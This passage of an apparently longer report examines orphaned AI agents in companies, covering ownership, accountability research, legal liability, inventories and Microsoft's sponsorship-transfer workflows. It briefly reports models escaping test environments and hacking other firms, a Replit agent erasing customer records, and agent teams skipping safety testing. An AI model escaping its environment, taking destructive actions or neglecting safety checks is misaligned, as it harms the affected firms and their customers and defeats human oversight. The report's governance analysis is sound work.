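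Supporters of named ownership can answer that this is a reason to design the role properly. One model is the UK's regime for bank managers, which requires senior managers to take "reasonable steps" to control their part of the business, not to guarantee that nothing goes wrong. Under that standard, the head of accounts payable could defend herself by showing that she had reviewed the payment agents first and had asked for more time. Her own manager would then have to explain the refusal. This meets the objection in principle, but only where a junior manager can safely put such a request in writing.

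### Whether people take more care when they must answer

Whether accountability improves people's judgement depends on how it works. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed experiments on a wide range of judgements and choices to find out when accountability reduces people's biases, when it makes no difference and when it makes the biases worse. They concluded that people think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy and be interested in how they decided rather than in a particular outcome. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to lean towards it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did.

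Accountability can therefore push managers in the wrong direction. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated advertising meeting in which accountability could lead professional agency staff to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to, rather than the most accurate information. If the finance director has boasted about the savings from Dana's agent, the manager who answers to him may be slow to report its errors.

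Studies of people who work with automation give mixed results. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots through simulated flights with opportunities for automation-related errors. Making some of the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

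Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked people to select job applicants with the help of an AI system. Some participants received general information about the system, some also learned that it could make errors, and some learned that they were responsible for the decision. Knowing about the errors led participants to check the system's recommendations more thoroughly, but being told they were responsible did not. The reminder was a weak form of accountability, since nobody's career depended on the result, and Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier flight simulations in which responsibility for accuracy did reduce overreliance. But many companies would do little more than send an agent's new owner a similar reminder, and a list of the ways the agent tends to fail might work better.

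#### Senior bankers and auditors

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime gives a better idea of what happens when careers are at stake. Since 2016, senior bankers have needed a regulator's approval and a written statement of their responsibilities. The Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, using interviews, regulatory data and a survey of 140 firms and their senior managers. Of the senior managers who responded, 94% said the regime had brought about positive and meaningful changes in behaviour. Some firms also reported better handovers between senior staff.

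These are regulated people telling their regulator that its rules work, and the Prudential Regulation Authority advises caution. There was also no comparison group. In an independent survey of bank employees, the share who agreed that their leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The rise fits the regulator's account, but other changes in banking could have contributed.

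*Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024) reports interviews with senior industry insiders. Some described more conscientious decisions and clearer records. Others said that managers had become defensive and called in lawyers to protect themselves. The interviewees also disagreed about whether the small number of enforcement cases meant that the regime was failing or that it was preventing trouble. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) proposes to reduce the burden on firms without undermining the regime's overall effect.

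The regime is an imperfect guide to AI agents because Dana is not a senior banker. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* summarises an industry survey of 60 senior managers at 25 banks, which found a marked change in attitudes among senior staff but less evidence of change among other staff. Most people who build or inherit agents have jobs more like those of the other staff.

Rules that require audit firms to name the lead partner allow a cleaner test, because they change little except whether the public can see who led the audit. US firms have had to disclose this name on a public form since January 2017. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared changes at newly affected companies with changes at companies that had already named their partner, and at others whose audits were signed just before the rule took effect. It found no statistically significant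 effect on eight of nine measures of audit quality. Audit fees rose by about 4% relative to the companies that had already named their partner, but not relative to those with earlier audits. The study covers only the first year, so it could have missed slower changes.

Being named may also have made some auditors defensive. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) found that after the rule, auditors issued more warnings that a company might not survive, and more of those warnings were false alarms. An AI agent's owner might similarly protect herself by sending every invoice to a clerk.

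Evidence from Europe is mixed. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, in *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate*, found no substantial change in quality after Dutch partners had to sign their own names. An earlier study by Carcello and Li, summarised in *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, found that quality improved in the UK. One possible reason for the weak results is that audit partners already answered to their firms and to regulators before the public knew their names. Naming a responsible person might make more difference for an agent that nobody was looking after, but these studies can't show that.

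#### A safety lead in a team of AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines why a team of agents can behave less safely than a single agent built on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. The researchers made it impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between patient safety and lower costs.

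The standard team had a project manager and eight coders, all of them AI agents. Each coder wrote one part of the software. The teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished system, to discover that it was missing sick patients, and to fix the problem if they discovered it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a crowd fail to help.

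They then tried several remedies, running each about 30 times on each of five Claude models. In the most relevant one, the manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and able to edit any file. This raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points on average, roughly closing the gap with a single agent. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did requiring them to refer concerns to the manager.

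Results varied widely around this average. The safety lead raised the score by 79 points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and made almost no difference for Opus 4.1. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, a safety lead alone added only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. A lead combined with a written safety specification added 8.5 points in the news task and 32 points in the sepsis task.

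The most useful lesson for human owners is that when each participant handles one piece of the work, a problem with the whole can be nobody's responsibility, and telling everyone that they are responsible may not fix this. The safety lead had one clear job and the power to change other agents' work. The head of accounts payable would need a similarly clear job and similar power, because responsibility for the agent is of little use if only IT can change it.

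The study provides almost no evidence about whether humans take more care when they are accountable. The safety lead was a model following an instruction, with no bonus or reputation at stake. It worked on a single project instead of overseeing 40 agents alongside another job. It also worked inside the team before the software was finished, whereas a human owner often looks at an agent from outside after it has acted. A company could reasonably add a safety agent to its teams because of this result, but it would still need a person to answer for that agent.

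The evidence modestly supports the claim that people take more care when they have to answer for the result. The effect seems most plausible when the person has real power and regularly has to explain her decisions to someone who understands them. There is little reason to expect much effect from only adding a name to a register.

### Who is legally liable

An AI agent has no legal personhood, so courts look to the people and companies behind it. In the ordinary case, where a company uses an agent for its own business, they usually look to that company, the deployer.

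Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. When he asked for the money, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument, held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to compensate him. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, but its reasoning would apply easily to a company whose agent misleads a supplier.

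When no contract or promise to a customer applies, an injured party often has to show that someone was careless. Employers must generally pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work, but software isn't an employee. The injured party may therefore argue that the company itself was careless in how it chose, configured or supervised the agent. Under a California law in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, though the injured party still has to prove the rest of the case.

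The law is less settled when an agent acts far outside what its deployer wanted, or when the fault may lie in the underlying model. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reports that the law doesn't make clear who is liable after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and hacked other companies. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also describes gaps in liability, especially for the companies that develop models.

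A new EU directive will fill part of the gap for consumers. It treats software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 as a product, so someone injured by defective software can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so Dana's employer couldn't use it to recover a stolen payment.

Naming an employee as an agent's owner usually changes none of this for outsiders. The company can't transfer its debt to the head of accounts payable by entering her name in a register, and the supplier would rather sue the company because it has more money. She could be personally liable if she had been careless and owed a duty to the person harmed, but that would depend more on her conduct and local law than on her title. In some countries, her employer could also try to recover its loss from her, although many legal systems restrict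 this.

The name can still matter as evidence. A written description of her role would help establish what she should have checked, and the lack of any owner might suggest that the company had supervised the agent badly. A register showing one manager responsible for 40 agents could also hurt the company by suggesting that it never provided enough oversight. Legislation can go further by attaching personal duties to a role. The UK's banking regulators, for example, can take action against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps. An ordinary company can't create that kind of public liability with an internal policy, though it can discipline or dismiss the person it named.

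### When a named owner is more than a name

The person has to know she has the role and agree to it, with a real chance to refuse. She needs to understand what the agent is for, what it can access and how it is likely to fail. She also needs the power to stop it without waiting for another department, and a way to get it changed. If the agent runs at six in the morning, somebody else may need to be on call to stop it.

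Her employer has to count the hours her required reviews will take. If she doesn't have that much time, it should give her fewer agents, reduce what they can do, or accept in writing that nobody is checking some of them. Whoever assigns the agents should answer for that choice.

Finally, somebody has to question the responsible human before there is a loss. A short review every few months would be enough, provided that the reviewer understands the agent and wants to know how she checks it, what she has found and what she has changed. She should have to answer for those steps, not for every outcome.

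Dana fails most of these tests once she has moved to procurement, even though she knows the agent better than anyone. The head of accounts payable could pass them, but only if IT gave her a way to stop the morning run and someone else took over some of her other 39 agents.

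## How agents come to be orphaned, and how many are

An AI agent is orphaned when it can still act but nobody attached to it can currently answer for it. Suppose Dana leaves the company before anyone has taken responsibility for her invoice agent. If the agent can still make payments, it is orphaned.

An agent can act as long as it has a working credential and a trigger, such as a schedule, an incoming email or a colleague's request. Once IT revokes the credential, the agent is only leftover software. A name in the register doesn't mean anyone can answer for the agent, because the named person may have left or may not know it exists. A quick test is to ask that person to explain what the agent does and have it stopped. Someone who can do both by the end of the day can answer for the agent, at least minimally. The manager with 40 agents could probably pass this test for most of them, so the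 ones she never reviews are neglected but not orphaned.

### Dormant, shadow and short-lived agents

Three other kinds of agent are easy to confuse with orphans.

| Kind of agent | Can it still act? | Can anyone answer for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Orphaned | Yes | No |
| Dormant | Yes, but it hasn't for a long time | Perhaps |
| Shadow | Yes | Often the employee who set it up, without the company's knowledge |
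| Short-lived | Only until its task ends | Usually whoever started the task |

A dormant agent may still have an attentive owner. One that helps prepare the annual accounts, for example, might do nothing for eleven months of the year. Dana's agent, by contrast, runs every morning and would never look dormant. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio agent security* (2026), a guide to common mistakes in its agent-building product, lists dormant and orphaned agents as separate risks, partly because finding them requires different searches.

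A shadow agent is one that nobody entered in the company's inventory. Shadow agents seem to be common, since Microsoft cites a 2025 survey in which 29% of employees used unsanctioned agents for work. The employee who built a shadow agent may look after it well, but when she leaves, it becomes an orphan that the company doesn't know it has. Strict rules can make this worse. Otsuka and colleagues argue that when a company blocks agents without approved credentials, employees who need them for legitimate work move to channels the company neither logs nor controls. A hard tie could have the same effect if registering an owner took weeks.

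Short-lived agents rarely exist long enough to lose their owners. A program might start an agent to check one invoice and shut it down seconds later. But an agent's credential can outlast it, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* warns. A thief could still use that credential, even though no agent is left to be orphaned.

### When "ownerless" and "orphaned" differ

*Control 3.6* is part of FSI-AgentGov, a governance framework for financial firms that use Microsoft's products. According to the framework, Microsoft's admin tools use "ownerless" narrowly, for an agent with no assigned owner. FSI-AgentGov calls an agent orphaned if it meets any of five conditions:

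1. It has no assigned owner.
2. Its owner or sponsor has left or has a disabled account.
3. Its maker, who built it in Microsoft's Power Platform, has a disabled account.
4. Someone has deleted its environment, the workspace that holds it.
5. Nobody has used it for a set period, typically 90 days.

The broader list covers Dana's agent, whose owner field would still have her name after she left. But an agent can meet some of the conditions even though somebody can answer for it. For instance, an agent with no technical owner may still have an active sponsor. A maker's departure is even weaker evidence that an agent is orphaned. If the head of accounts payable had become the agent's sponsor, Dana could leave without orphaning it. Deleting the environment probably stops the agent from running, although someone may still have to clean up its connections to other systems.

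Inactivity fits the definition of an orphaned agent least well, because it measures whether people use an agent, not whether anyone is responsible for it. If agents counted as orphaned after 90 days without use, one that only prepared the annual accounts would count for most of the year, while an abandoned agent that paid invoices every morning would not count at all.

Inactivity is a good reason to investigate an agent, but it doesn't make the agent an orphan. An attentive owner would probably have retired an agent that nobody needed, and an unused agent still has access that an attacker could exploit. Microsoft's guide also says that dormant components often lack active ownership. But FSI-AgentGov itself rates a missing owner as a critical risk and inactivity as only a medium one. A company would do better to ask the owner after 90 days of inactivity whether the agent is still needed, and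 to treat the agent as orphaned if nobody can answer.

### What happens after Dana leaves

What the invoice agent does next depends on whose credentials it uses. If it still connects through Dana's account, it stops soon after IT disables that account. Microsoft's *How to manage orphan flows when the owner leaves the organization* explains that workflows, an older kind of automation, may start failing when their owner leaves because their connections rely on an identity that is no longer valid.

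The agent could stop halfway through a job. Suppose IT disables Dana's account after the agent sends a payment but before it marks the invoice as paid. The invoice still looks unpaid, so a clerk may pay it again. The next morning the agent fails to log in, and the error message goes to Dana's closed mailbox.

An agent that can't log in is broken rather than orphaned, but repairing it may be more dangerous than leaving it broken. With suppliers complaining, someone in IT might restart payments by reactivating Dana's account or connecting the agent to a shared service account. If that person doesn't also find someone to answer for the agent, it becomes orphaned.

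If the agent has its own credentials, it logs in at six the morning after Dana leaves and pays the invoices as usual. The suppliers are happy and nobody has a reason to ask who is in charge of the agent, but three jobs go undone.

Nobody reviews its access. The company might lower the limit for unsupervised payments to €1,000, but the agent would keep its old limit of €2,000 because the request to update it went to Dana. If the company's access reviews count a missing reply as approval, the agent could pass one every quarter.

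Nobody answers an orphaned agent's alerts either. The agent might correctly flag a supplier's new bank details as suspicious but send the warning to an address that no longer works. A safeguard that depends on a human reply is then useless.

Nobody retires the agent. When the company moves its payables to a service centre in another city, the new team sets up its own system. Some suppliers keep writing to the old mailbox as well, so the company starts paying them twice.

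An agent that runs under a person's account tends to fail visibly when that person leaves, which is disruptive but lets the company notice that the agent has lost its owner. An agent with its own account can run unattended for years.

### The owner who no longer knows the agent

An agent can also become orphaned while its named owner still works for the company. Suppose Dana stays in procurement for three years. In that time, colleagues edit the agent's instructions, IT connects it to a second mailbox, and the vendor replaces the underlying model. The register still lists Dana, and her account is active, but she could only describe the version she built. If she has also lost the right to stop the agent, she fails both parts of the test.

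This can be harder to fix than a blank owner field, which an administrator would know to fill. Seeing Dana's name there, the administrator may assume the company has already found someone. Her successor could end up in the same position by accepting the agent along with a dozen others and never opening it.

The company can't assume that some department will notice. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Two Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions*, 28% of respondents said the security department led on agent identity and access, 21% named development or engineering, 19% named IT, and only 9% named the identity management team.

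### What the published figures measure

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of orphaned agents. People instead quote figures on unused agents, machine accounts, monitoring or login methods, and most of these figures come from companies that sell products to manage these things.

#### Unused and unknown agents

Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* examines agents at the company's customers, including "agentic chatbots" such as custom versions of ChatGPT that users have connected to company systems. Of these chatbots, 65.4% had never been used since their creation, but their access remained active. In the Help Net Security interview *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Token Security's chief executive compared these unused chatbots to the orphaned accounts that conventional software leaves behind.

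The data don't fully support the comparison. A chatbot that nobody uses may still have a creator who could delete it, and Token Security says only that nobody owns such chatbots "in some cases". It doesn't give the number of chatbots behind the percentage, and it sells software that discovers agents. The figure is better evidence against using inactivity to define orphans. If it held for other companies, a 90-day rule would label most of their older chatbots orphaned, making the real orphans hard to find.

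Chatbots may not be the main worry, since they usually wait for a person to type something. Token Security says 68.6% of the agents at its customers run on employees' own computers with those employees' credentials. Many of those should stop working when the employee returns the computer and loses the account. The agents most likely to remain active after their owners leave are the ones that run in the background under their own identities, and the 65.4% figure doesn't cover them.

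Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals. Token Security also paid for this survey and helped write the questions. The headline overstates the main result, which is that 82% of respondents reported discovering at least one previously unknown agent in the past year. Those agents were no longer unknown once discovered, and they may have had owners all along. More worryingly, 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents, so many of them must also have found agents they hadn't known about. Respondents were less confident in *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 300 security executives by Okta, which sells identity software. Fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were.

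In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents. Without one, an agent that loses its owner may keep running because nobody is responsible for switching it off.

#### The ratio of 144 to 1

Otsuka and colleagues repeat a claim that non-human identities outnumber human ones by 144 to 1. The figure comes from Entro Security's *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025), which puts the ratio a year earlier at 92 to 1. Entro analysed over 27 million non-human identities in the first half of 2025, according to Cabra's *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl* (2025). Entro sells security for these identities, and its data come from its own customers.

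Entro's ratio counts non-human identities, which are any identities that software or a machine uses, including the accounts behind backups, websites and payroll programs. AI agents are only some of these, and the ratio doesn't show how many, so it doesn't mean that a company has 144 AI agents for every employee.

Cabra's figures on age are more useful. About 7.5% of machine identities in cloud systems were between five and ten years old, while the median employee had been in the job for 3.9 years. Many of the people who created those identities have probably left. Some of the identities will have new owners, so this is not a count of orphans either. Almost all of them are older than today's AI agents, so they show what has happened with conventional software. The same could happen with agents if companies manage them the same way.

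#### Agents with identities of their own

The finding that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities comes from a survey for Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. According to Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026), the polling company Opinion Matters surveyed 750 technology executives and managers in December 2025, 500 in the United States and 250 in the United Kingdom, all at firms with at least 250 employees. Shadow AI Watch mentions a second survey of 919 technical staff, so it is unclear which group produced the 21.9%.

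Otsuka and colleagues assign shared API keys and human credentials to the remaining organisations, but that division looks wrong. Quinn reports in *1.5 Million Enterprise AI Agents At Risk of 'Going Rogue'* that 46% of respondents relied on API keys, 44% on generic tokens and about 18% on a more secure method. These figures add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently choose several methods, and a company that treats its agents as independent could also use API keys.

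Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) gives a higher figure, reporting that 36% of organisations give an agent its own identity and 43% use a shared or generic service account. Many use more than one method. The two surveys measured different things, since a company can create an account for an agent without treating the agent as an independent entity in its security policies.

Neither result measures whether anyone is responsible for the agents, because an agent with its own account may have no sponsor and one on a shared key may have a very careful one. The figures do suggest that when people leave, agents that use their accounts will often stop, while agents that use shared accounts or have their own will usually keep running.

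Gravitee also estimates that 1.5 million agents are "ungoverned", about half of the three million it believes large firms have deployed. It bases this on respondents' reports that their firms monitor or secure an average of only 47% of their agents. This doesn't measure how many agents are orphaned, because an agent can have a responsible human without being monitored, or be closely monitored while all its alerts go to somebody who has left.

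### Whether orphaned agents have caused harm

Documented cases of an AI agent doing harm because nobody was responsible for it are hard to find. *Identity and Authorization* (Kolhe, 2026) lists several prominent agent failures and traces them all to systems that treat agents like users. Kolhe works on AI agent products at Okta, so the diagnosis suits what the company sells. Even so, Kolhe attributes none of the failures to a missing owner. In one, a coding agent from the software company Replit erased 1,206 customer records while the person who had given it the work was still using it.

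The closest case on the list is the 2025 breach of Drift, a Salesloft chat product that businesses connect to their customer records. Attackers used stolen tokens for those connections to reach data at more than 700 organisations. According to Kolhe, tokens had stayed active for months after the work they served had ended. Someone responsible for each connection might have cancelled those no longer needed. But the attackers relied on stolen tokens, and many of the affected companies may have had a suitable owner for their connection.

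In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that state-backed Russian hackers had read the email of some of its staff, including senior leaders. They got in through an old test account and used a legacy test application that still had powerful access to the company's main systems. The case shows that something left over from a test can be valuable to an attacker, even at a company that sells security products, though the application was conventional software and may have had an owner.

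The shortage of clear cases is only weak evidence that orphaned agents are safe. Public reports of a breach tend to focus on how the attackers got in, and may not mention whether anyone was still responsible for the account. Companies have also been using AI agents for only a few years, so many of the people who built them haven't left yet.

### How an inventory finds orphans

A company can find many orphaned agents by making an inventory of the agents in every product it uses, including each agent's owner, sponsor and maker. It then checks those names against the directory or the human-resources department's list of leavers. If one of those people has left, an administrator looks into the agent and decides whether to find it a new owner, disable it or delete it.

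The number of orphaned agents a company finds depends on what its software counts. Microsoft's dashboard of agents with no owner covers only agents that their creators have shared with others, and its count changes when an employee's account is "hard deleted", meaning permanently erased. Microsoft normally keeps a deleted account recoverable for 30 days first, and a company may leave a former employee's account disabled for much longer, perhaps to preserve records. During that time, the employee's agents could be orphaned without appearing in the count. Microsoft's security software has a separate search for agents whose owners have disabled accounts, which would find them sooner.

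This is why FSI-AgentGov tells firms not to rely on one dashboard. *Control 3.6* lists ten warning signs, including a missing owner, a departed sponsor, an expired licence and a broken connection, and says that Microsoft's card for ownerless agents covers only the missing owner. Firms have to collect the other nine from different tools and combine them in a single register. The tenth sign is a shadow agent, which the framework elsewhere treats as a separate problem. To find shadow agents, a firm has to scan its systems and look for agents missing from its register.

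A scan of Microsoft's products will miss an agent that an employee built on another company's website with a personal login. An orphaned agent can also go unnoticed if its sponsor is a team account, because the sponsor field still contains a valid name after everyone on the team has left.

The largest gap may be people who change roles within an organization. For government cloud systems that lack the automated tools, FSI-AgentGov prescribes a manual check every three months against lists of people who left in the previous 90 days and of disabled accounts. Dana would have been on neither list after she moved to procurement.

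A company can estimate how much this matters. If agents lose their owners at a steady rate, the number orphaned at any time is roughly

*N* = *rT*

where *r* is the number that lose their owner each day and *T* is the average number of days before someone takes over the agent or stops it. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, each with a different owner, and 150 of those people leave every year. FSI-AgentGov requires monthly checks for low-risk personal agents and allows 30 days to deal with one that has no owner. On average, an agent would wait 15 days for the next check and up to 30 more for a solution, so *N* would be at most about 150/365 × 45 ≈ 18. If the company found each case at once and fixed it within a week, as the framework demands for its most important agents, there would be no more than three.

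Now suppose that another 100 owners a year move to jobs in which they can no longer answer for their agents. Checks that look only for leavers won't find these agents until their owners leave the company too. Even if 15% of these owners leave each year, the company would have about 90 undetected agents after one year and 170 after two. Checking the leavers list more often would barely change that. The company would have to treat job changes as a warning sign too, or regularly ask every owner to explain what their agent does and count anyone who doesn't reply as unable to explain.

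## Reassigning agents when people change jobs

Under a hard tie, a company must act whenever an agent's responsible human changes jobs. When Dana moves to procurement, her employer must either transfer responsibility for the invoice agent to someone else (reassignment) or switch the agent off. Reassignment is the main ongoing work a hard tie requires. When it fails, the company is left with either an orphaned agent or a stopped process.

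### Handing over the invoice agent

A complete handover has six steps, and any of them can go wrong.

Reassignment starts with a change in the personnel record. Software that watches for departures usually relies on a leave date. *Troubleshooting*, a guide to problems with Microsoft's agent directory from the FSI-AgentGov framework, says this date may be missing because the link between the HR system and the directory has broken, or because the person was a contractor whom HR never recorded. A job move has no leave date, so the company has to choose which changes in the record count as a move. If it watches only the department field, it will miss a clerk who stays in finance but switches from paying suppliers to preparing tax returns.

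Someone then has to find the person's agents. A search for agents that list Dana as sponsor will miss any with an empty sponsor field. It will also miss the first version of her invoice agent, because it used her account and had no identity of its own. The company should ask Dana for a list before she moves, although she may have forgotten some.

Next, the company has to choose a successor. In accounts payable, the clerk who handles the invoices that the agent can't process probably knows its weaknesses best, but the head of the department has more authority to stop it. Choosing whoever the directory lists as Dana's manager is quick, but that person may have neither the knowledge nor the authority.

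The company then has to tell the successor about the agent and ask her to take responsibility for it. Ideally, Dana would show her what it does, where it has gone wrong and who relies on it, which is much easier before Dana's last day. If she refuses, somebody else has to answer for the agent while the company keeps looking.

Once she has accepted, she should review the agent's access with whoever manages it technically. IT has to move the agent off Dana's account and remove Dana's right to edit it. The agent may also have permissions it no longer needs. A new owner has a strong incentive to leave those alone, because removing the wrong one could stop payments in her first week, while keeping an unnecessary one may never cause visible trouble.

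Finally, she decides whether to keep, change or retire the agent. If she does nothing, the company keeps it. Microsoft's *Configure and Apply Agent Lifecycle Management* warns that blocking or deleting an agent affects the people who depend on it. Disabling the agent for one full cycle of its work before deleting it would show who most of those people are. A month might be enough for the invoice agent, but an agent that prepares the annual accounts would need a year.

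### How Microsoft transfers sponsorship

Microsoft's Entra directory can handle some of these steps through lifecycle workflows, which are lists of tasks that run when an employee joins, moves or leaves. One template is for sponsors who leave, and by default it runs on their last day. Another is for sponsors who change roles, and it runs when a chosen detail in their directory record changes or when they join or leave a group. Each template includes tasks that email the manager and any co-sponsors and transfer the agents to the manager. The templates require an Agent 365 licence, which has a list price of $15 per user per month, according to the software consultancy Simform.

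According to Microsoft's *Lifecycle Workflow built-in tasks*, the transfer task adds the employee's manager as a sponsor of every agent identity the employee sponsors, and removes the employee. It works only if the directory lists a manager for that employee. The task has no settings of its own, so an administrator can't configure it to choose a different successor or skip certain agents.

This could assign the agent to the wrong manager when Dana moves. If HR updates her department and manager together, the workflow will start after the update and probably transfer the agent to the head of procurement. The person who chooses suppliers would then be responsible for the agent that pays them. The task would also transfer any agent that Dana still needed in her new job. An administrator could avoid choosing the wrong manager by running the workflow by hand before HR changes the record.

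The emails only notify the manager. In Microsoft's sample wording, she learns that the employee has moved and that "you have taken over their agent ID sponsorships", but the sample doesn't list the agents. She can give them to a different sponsor, but the task has no step in which she accepts or refuses them. According to Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios*, the workflows ensure that a human acknowledges every change, but an email that nobody has to answer can't ensure that.

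*Troubleshooting* describes a stricter process as Microsoft's default, in which the manager can decline an agent and the workflow suspends the agent if nobody else takes it within 30 days. Microsoft's description of the task includes neither rule, so a company that wants them will probably have to build them itself.

The task also leaves technical ownership unchanged, which matters because a sponsor can disable an agent but can't re-enable it. Microsoft's documentation used to say that sponsors could enable agents. Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), part of a website that tracks changes to the documentation, records the September correction. If Dana was the only technical owner and has left, a new sponsor who stops the morning run as a precaution will need an administrator to restart it.

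### Whether the transfer happens by itself

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether a company needs a workflow to reassign agents. *Manage agent identities in your organization* says that when a sponsor leaves, Entra "automatically reassigns sponsorship to the sponsor's manager." Microsoft's workflow guidance likewise says that if a company has set up no workflows, the agents pass to the manager and nobody receives an alert. But Microsoft's setup instructions present the transfer as a task that an administrator must add to a workflow.

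Microsoft promises the built-in transfer only for sponsors who leave the company, so without a workflow, Dana would probably still be the agent's sponsor after her move to procurement.

For leavers, the evidence favours the setup instructions. An earlier version of those instructions listed only the two email tasks, and Microsoft's preview announcement described workflows that would notify a company so that it could reassign responsibility. Microsoft added the transfer task later, and would have had little reason to add it for leavers if Entra already transferred sponsorship automatically. Microsoft's release notes attribute the automatic transfer to the new workflow templates. Simform also concludes that sponsorship transfers only through the workflow task, and adds that Entra doesn't check by itself whether a sponsor's account is disabled. The overview may mean only that the transfer needs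 no further action once an administrator has set up a workflow.

This evidence isn't conclusive, because Entra could have a built-in transfer that happens at another point, such as when the company deletes the leaver's account. A company could check by making a test user the sponsor of a test agent, disabling and later deleting the user, and looking at the agent's sponsor after each step. Until it has done so, it should assume that sponsorship doesn't transfer without a workflow.

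In a company without a workflow, the agent's sponsor is then either somebody who has left or a manager who doesn't know she has it. If nobody else is responsible for the agent, it is orphaned, at least until the manager finds out, and its permissions still work. A silent transfer to the manager may be harder to detect, because a search for departed sponsors would find an agent that still lists the person who left, but not one that lists the manager.

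### 750 handovers a year

To see how much work a hard tie creates, imagine a company with 1,000 staff who are each responsible for three agents. Every year, 15% of the staff leave and another 10% change jobs internally. The number of reassignments is

1,000 × 3 × (0.15 + 0.10) = 750 a year

or about three every working day.

The company can manage this workload. If each handover takes the old and new owners an hour each, the total is 1,500 hours a year, less than one full-time job. But the work arrives unevenly. People who are leaving have to explain their agents in a last week already full of other handovers, and a reorganisation can move dozens of agents at once. For reorganisations, *Troubleshooting* recommends getting an approved list that matches each old sponsor to a new one, checking that every new sponsor has an active account, and inspecting 5% of the transfers afterwards.

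Failed handovers are more worrying. If 5% fail, about 38 agents are orphaned each year. A rate like that doesn't require much carelessness. If each of the six steps works 99% of the time, and failures at different steps are unrelated, the share of handovers that fail somewhere is

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6%

A workflow reduces the manual work but can fail. *Troubleshooting* includes cases in which somebody has switched the workflow off, its filter leaves out the person leaving, the manager who should inherit the agents has a disabled account, or the manager receives the notice but the transfer never happens. If nobody checks for these failures, the company will have more than 110 orphaned agents after three years.

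Even a successful transfer can leave an agent with somebody who knows little about it. A manager with eight direct reports can expect to inherit

8 × 3 × 0.15 = 3.6 agents a year

from leavers alone. If she also takes over the agents of people who move to other departments, she will inherit six a year.

Suppose she inherits only from leavers and keeps everything. After three years she has about 11 inherited agents as well as her own three. When she leaves, all 14 go to her manager, who may never have met the people who built most of them. Agents can keep moving up the hierarchy this way, to people who know less and less about them.

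The total number of agents can also grow. The company gains 450 agents a year if it replaces everyone who leaves, each new employee builds three agents, and nobody retires the old ones. After three years it has 4,350 agents instead of 3,000, and the same number of staff to look after them.

A transfer to the manager makes more sense as a temporary arrangement. She is usually easy to identify and may know who should take the agent next. The company could give her 30 days to pass it to someone who uses it, retire it, or explain why she should keep it. *Troubleshooting* also suggests a quarterly report on any sponsor with more than ten agents. The manager in this example would have more than ten after about two years.

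### What to do when a handover might fail

Companies can reduce the damage from failed handovers in several ways. The choice depends largely on whether the agent's work can stop.

| Remedy | What happens when Dana leaves | Cost if the work can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Several sponsors | The remaining sponsors stay responsible | No interruption, but each may leave the agent to the others |
| An heir named in advance | The heir takes over | No interruption, provided the heir is still in the job |
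| Expiry unless renewed | The agent runs until its renewal date | It may stop on a bad day if nobody renews it |
| Suspension until someone accepts | The agent stops immediately | People have to do its work |
| Fresh verification of the new owner | The successor proves who she is before taking over | A delay, unless someone else is responsible in the meantime |

#### More than one sponsor

Microsoft allows an agent to have up to 100 sponsors, including at most five groups. Even a second sponsor helps, because if each has a 25% chance of leaving or moving in a given year, the chance that both do so is about 6%. This assumes that their moves are unrelated, which is often not the case in a reorganisation.

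Adding sponsors can also make it less clear who should act, the same problem Srinivasan and colleagues found in teams of AI agents. One lead sponsor and a deputy would be better than five equal sponsors.

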